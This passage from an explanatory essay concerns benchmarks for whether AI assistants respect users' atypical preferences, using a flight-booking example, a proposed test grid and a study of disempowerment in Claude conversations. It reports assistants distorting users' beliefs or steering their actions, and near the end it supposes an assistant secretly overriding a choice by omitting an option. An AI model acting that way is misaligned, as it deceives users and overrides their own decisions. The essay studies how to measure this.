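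Bayes' rule can still be used to check a model's estimates. If a model states the same probabilities as in the original traveller example, its estimate after one long flight should be 32%. An answer of 60% would give the flight too much weight, and 8% would give it too little. But a model that moves from 0.1% to 0.9% updates consistently and is still wrong about how common the preference is in the population, so a test also needs outside evidence of that frequency.

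### A proposed test

None of these benchmarks varies all four factors. The flight-booking game varies the user's distance from the prior and the amount of evidence, but the assistant can't ask questions, and every wrong recommendation is scored the same. ADAPT counts questions but doesn't vary how much they bother the user. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to varying this in *PrefIx*, where some simulated users want frequent confirmation and others don't. They report that language-model judges rated user experience 7.6% higher on average when agents took such preferences into account.

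The grid below is an untried proposal for a test that combines the four factors. It uses the earlier figures for slips, wrong bookings and non-refundable tickets. The penalty for a question is again 0.1, but rises to 0.25 for a user who dislikes questions. The last column covers a much rarer preference. One traveller in a thousand might want as many stops as possible because they collect airports. In the test, users answer questions accurately. "Usual" means booking what most people want, and "follow" means booking what the record suggests.

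| Record so far | Long flights (5%), ordinary ticket | Long flights, user dislikes questions | Long flights, non-refundable ticket | Extra stops (0.1%), ordinary ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No choices | Usual | Usual | Ask | Usual |
| One unusual | Ask | Ask | Ask | Usual |
| Two unusual, one usual | Ask | Ask | Ask | Usual |
| Two unusual | Ask | Follow | Ask | Usual |
| Three unusual | Follow | Follow | Ask | Ask |
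| Five unusual | Follow | Follow | Follow | Follow |

No simple rule gives the right response in every cell of this grid. When a user makes two unusual choices, for example, any of the three responses can be right, depending on the stakes, the user's patience and how rare the preference is.

As in the training data, each unusual record should come from some users who have the preference and some who slipped. The assistant can't distinguish them without asking, so the best response is the same for both, but a wrong booking harms them in different ways. The test should therefore report two error rates:

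- **Wrongly normalising:** among users who have the unusual preference, the share who end up with the usual option.
- **Wrongly crediting slips:** among users who want the usual option but have picked the unusual one at least once, the share who end up with the unusual option.

For an ordinary ticket, after two earlier bookings by each of the 1,000 travellers, four assistants would score as follows.

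| Assistant | Wrongly normalises | Wrongly credits slips | Travellers questioned | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always books the short flight | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.050 |
| Copies the latest choice | 10% | 53% | 0% | 0.100 |
| Always asks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.100 |
| Follows the grid | 19% | 0% | 5% | 0.015 |

Even an assistant that follows the grid wrongly normalises 19% of the people who like long flights. These users slipped at least once in their two bookings, so their records look ordinary, and questioning everyone with such a record would do more harm than good. An assistant should therefore aim for a rate of 19% rather than zero. If its rate is far higher, it trusts the norm too much. If its rate is far lower, the next two columns show whether it is taking slips for real preferences or asking too many people.

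The assistant should also state its probability before acting, as in *BASIL*. Two assistants may both book a short flight after three long ones, but need different corrections. One may think the preference is almost unheard of, while the other barely responds to evidence. Repeating the grid on other tasks would show whether an assistant has learned to weigh evidence in general or only how to handle flight bookings.

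### Who plays the users

Language models play the users in most of these tests, and they may share the common-sense expectations that the tests examine. A model told to play somebody who likes long flights may give in as soon as the assistant mentions a shorter one, because most people would choose the shorter flight. The assistant would then get credit for overriding a preference that a real person would have defended.

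Quality checks remove badly written test cases, but they can also remove cases in which the user has unusual tastes. For *HumanAgencyBench*, GPT-4.1 wrote the messages and then scored 3,000 candidates for each behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues kept the best 2,000 and chose the final 500 from those. In the October benchmark, a language model playing the user ranked the candidate replies, and the researchers kept a turn only if every acceptable reply ranked above every faulty one. If the simulated user preferred a supposedly faulty reply, the pipeline generated new replies, up to six times.

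A safer design fixes the preferences as numbers and uses a formula to make the choices, as in the flight game. A language model only puts the choices into words, so its expectations can't change them. The formula's weakness is that real people don't make mistakes at a steady 10% rate. *ACCORD* takes an intermediate approach, using a second language model call to check each of the user's replies against the instructions and have it rewritten if they conflict.

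Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the replies that OpenAI's o3 had scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. Language-model judges agreed with one another more, at 0.72 to 0.80. They may be more careful than people paid by the task, and Sturgeon and colleagues tended to side with the models when they examined disagreements. The models may also agree because their scores reflect similar expectations.

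Agreement with the average person is weak evidence that a model judge is fair to atypical users, because the average person may also find a request for a longer flight odd. Where possible, a test should compare the outcome with the user's recorded preference instead of using a judge. *ACCORD* does this for travel, using a program to check each booking against the user's requirements.

Real atypical users would be better still, but it is hard to find enough of them. Measuring a 19% error rate to within five percentage points takes about 240 people who have the preference. If 5% of travellers like long flights, researchers would have to recruit about 4,800 travellers at random to find 240 who do. For a preference held by one person in a thousand, they would have to recruit about 240,000 people. Recruiting where such people gather, such as forums for airport collectors, would be more practical,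 though people who discuss a taste in public may hold it more firmly than others who share it.

### What users' ratings miss

Real conversations are plentiful, and many come with ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace their values with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what happened afterwards.

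Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Clear signs that users had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, since few people return to a chatbot to report a regret.

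In a separate set of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were well below average where users showed signs of having already acted against their values. People may approve of an answer that makes a decision for them until they see the result, so a test that relies on immediate ratings could favour an assistant that overrides its users.

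Sharma and colleagues also examined a preference model, which developers use during training to score answers by predicting which ones people will prefer. This one was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to pick the best from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering answers among those picked hardly changed as the sets grew. The preference model didn't favour such answers as strongly as the users' ratings might suggest, but it didn't discourage them. The prompts were artificial, so the result doesn't show how often this matters in ordinary use.

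The study covers one company's assistant and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't compare users' choices with their earlier ones. It would also miss cases where the assistant secretly overrides a user's choice, such as by leaving the eleven-hour flight off the list, because the user would appear satisfied in the transcript.
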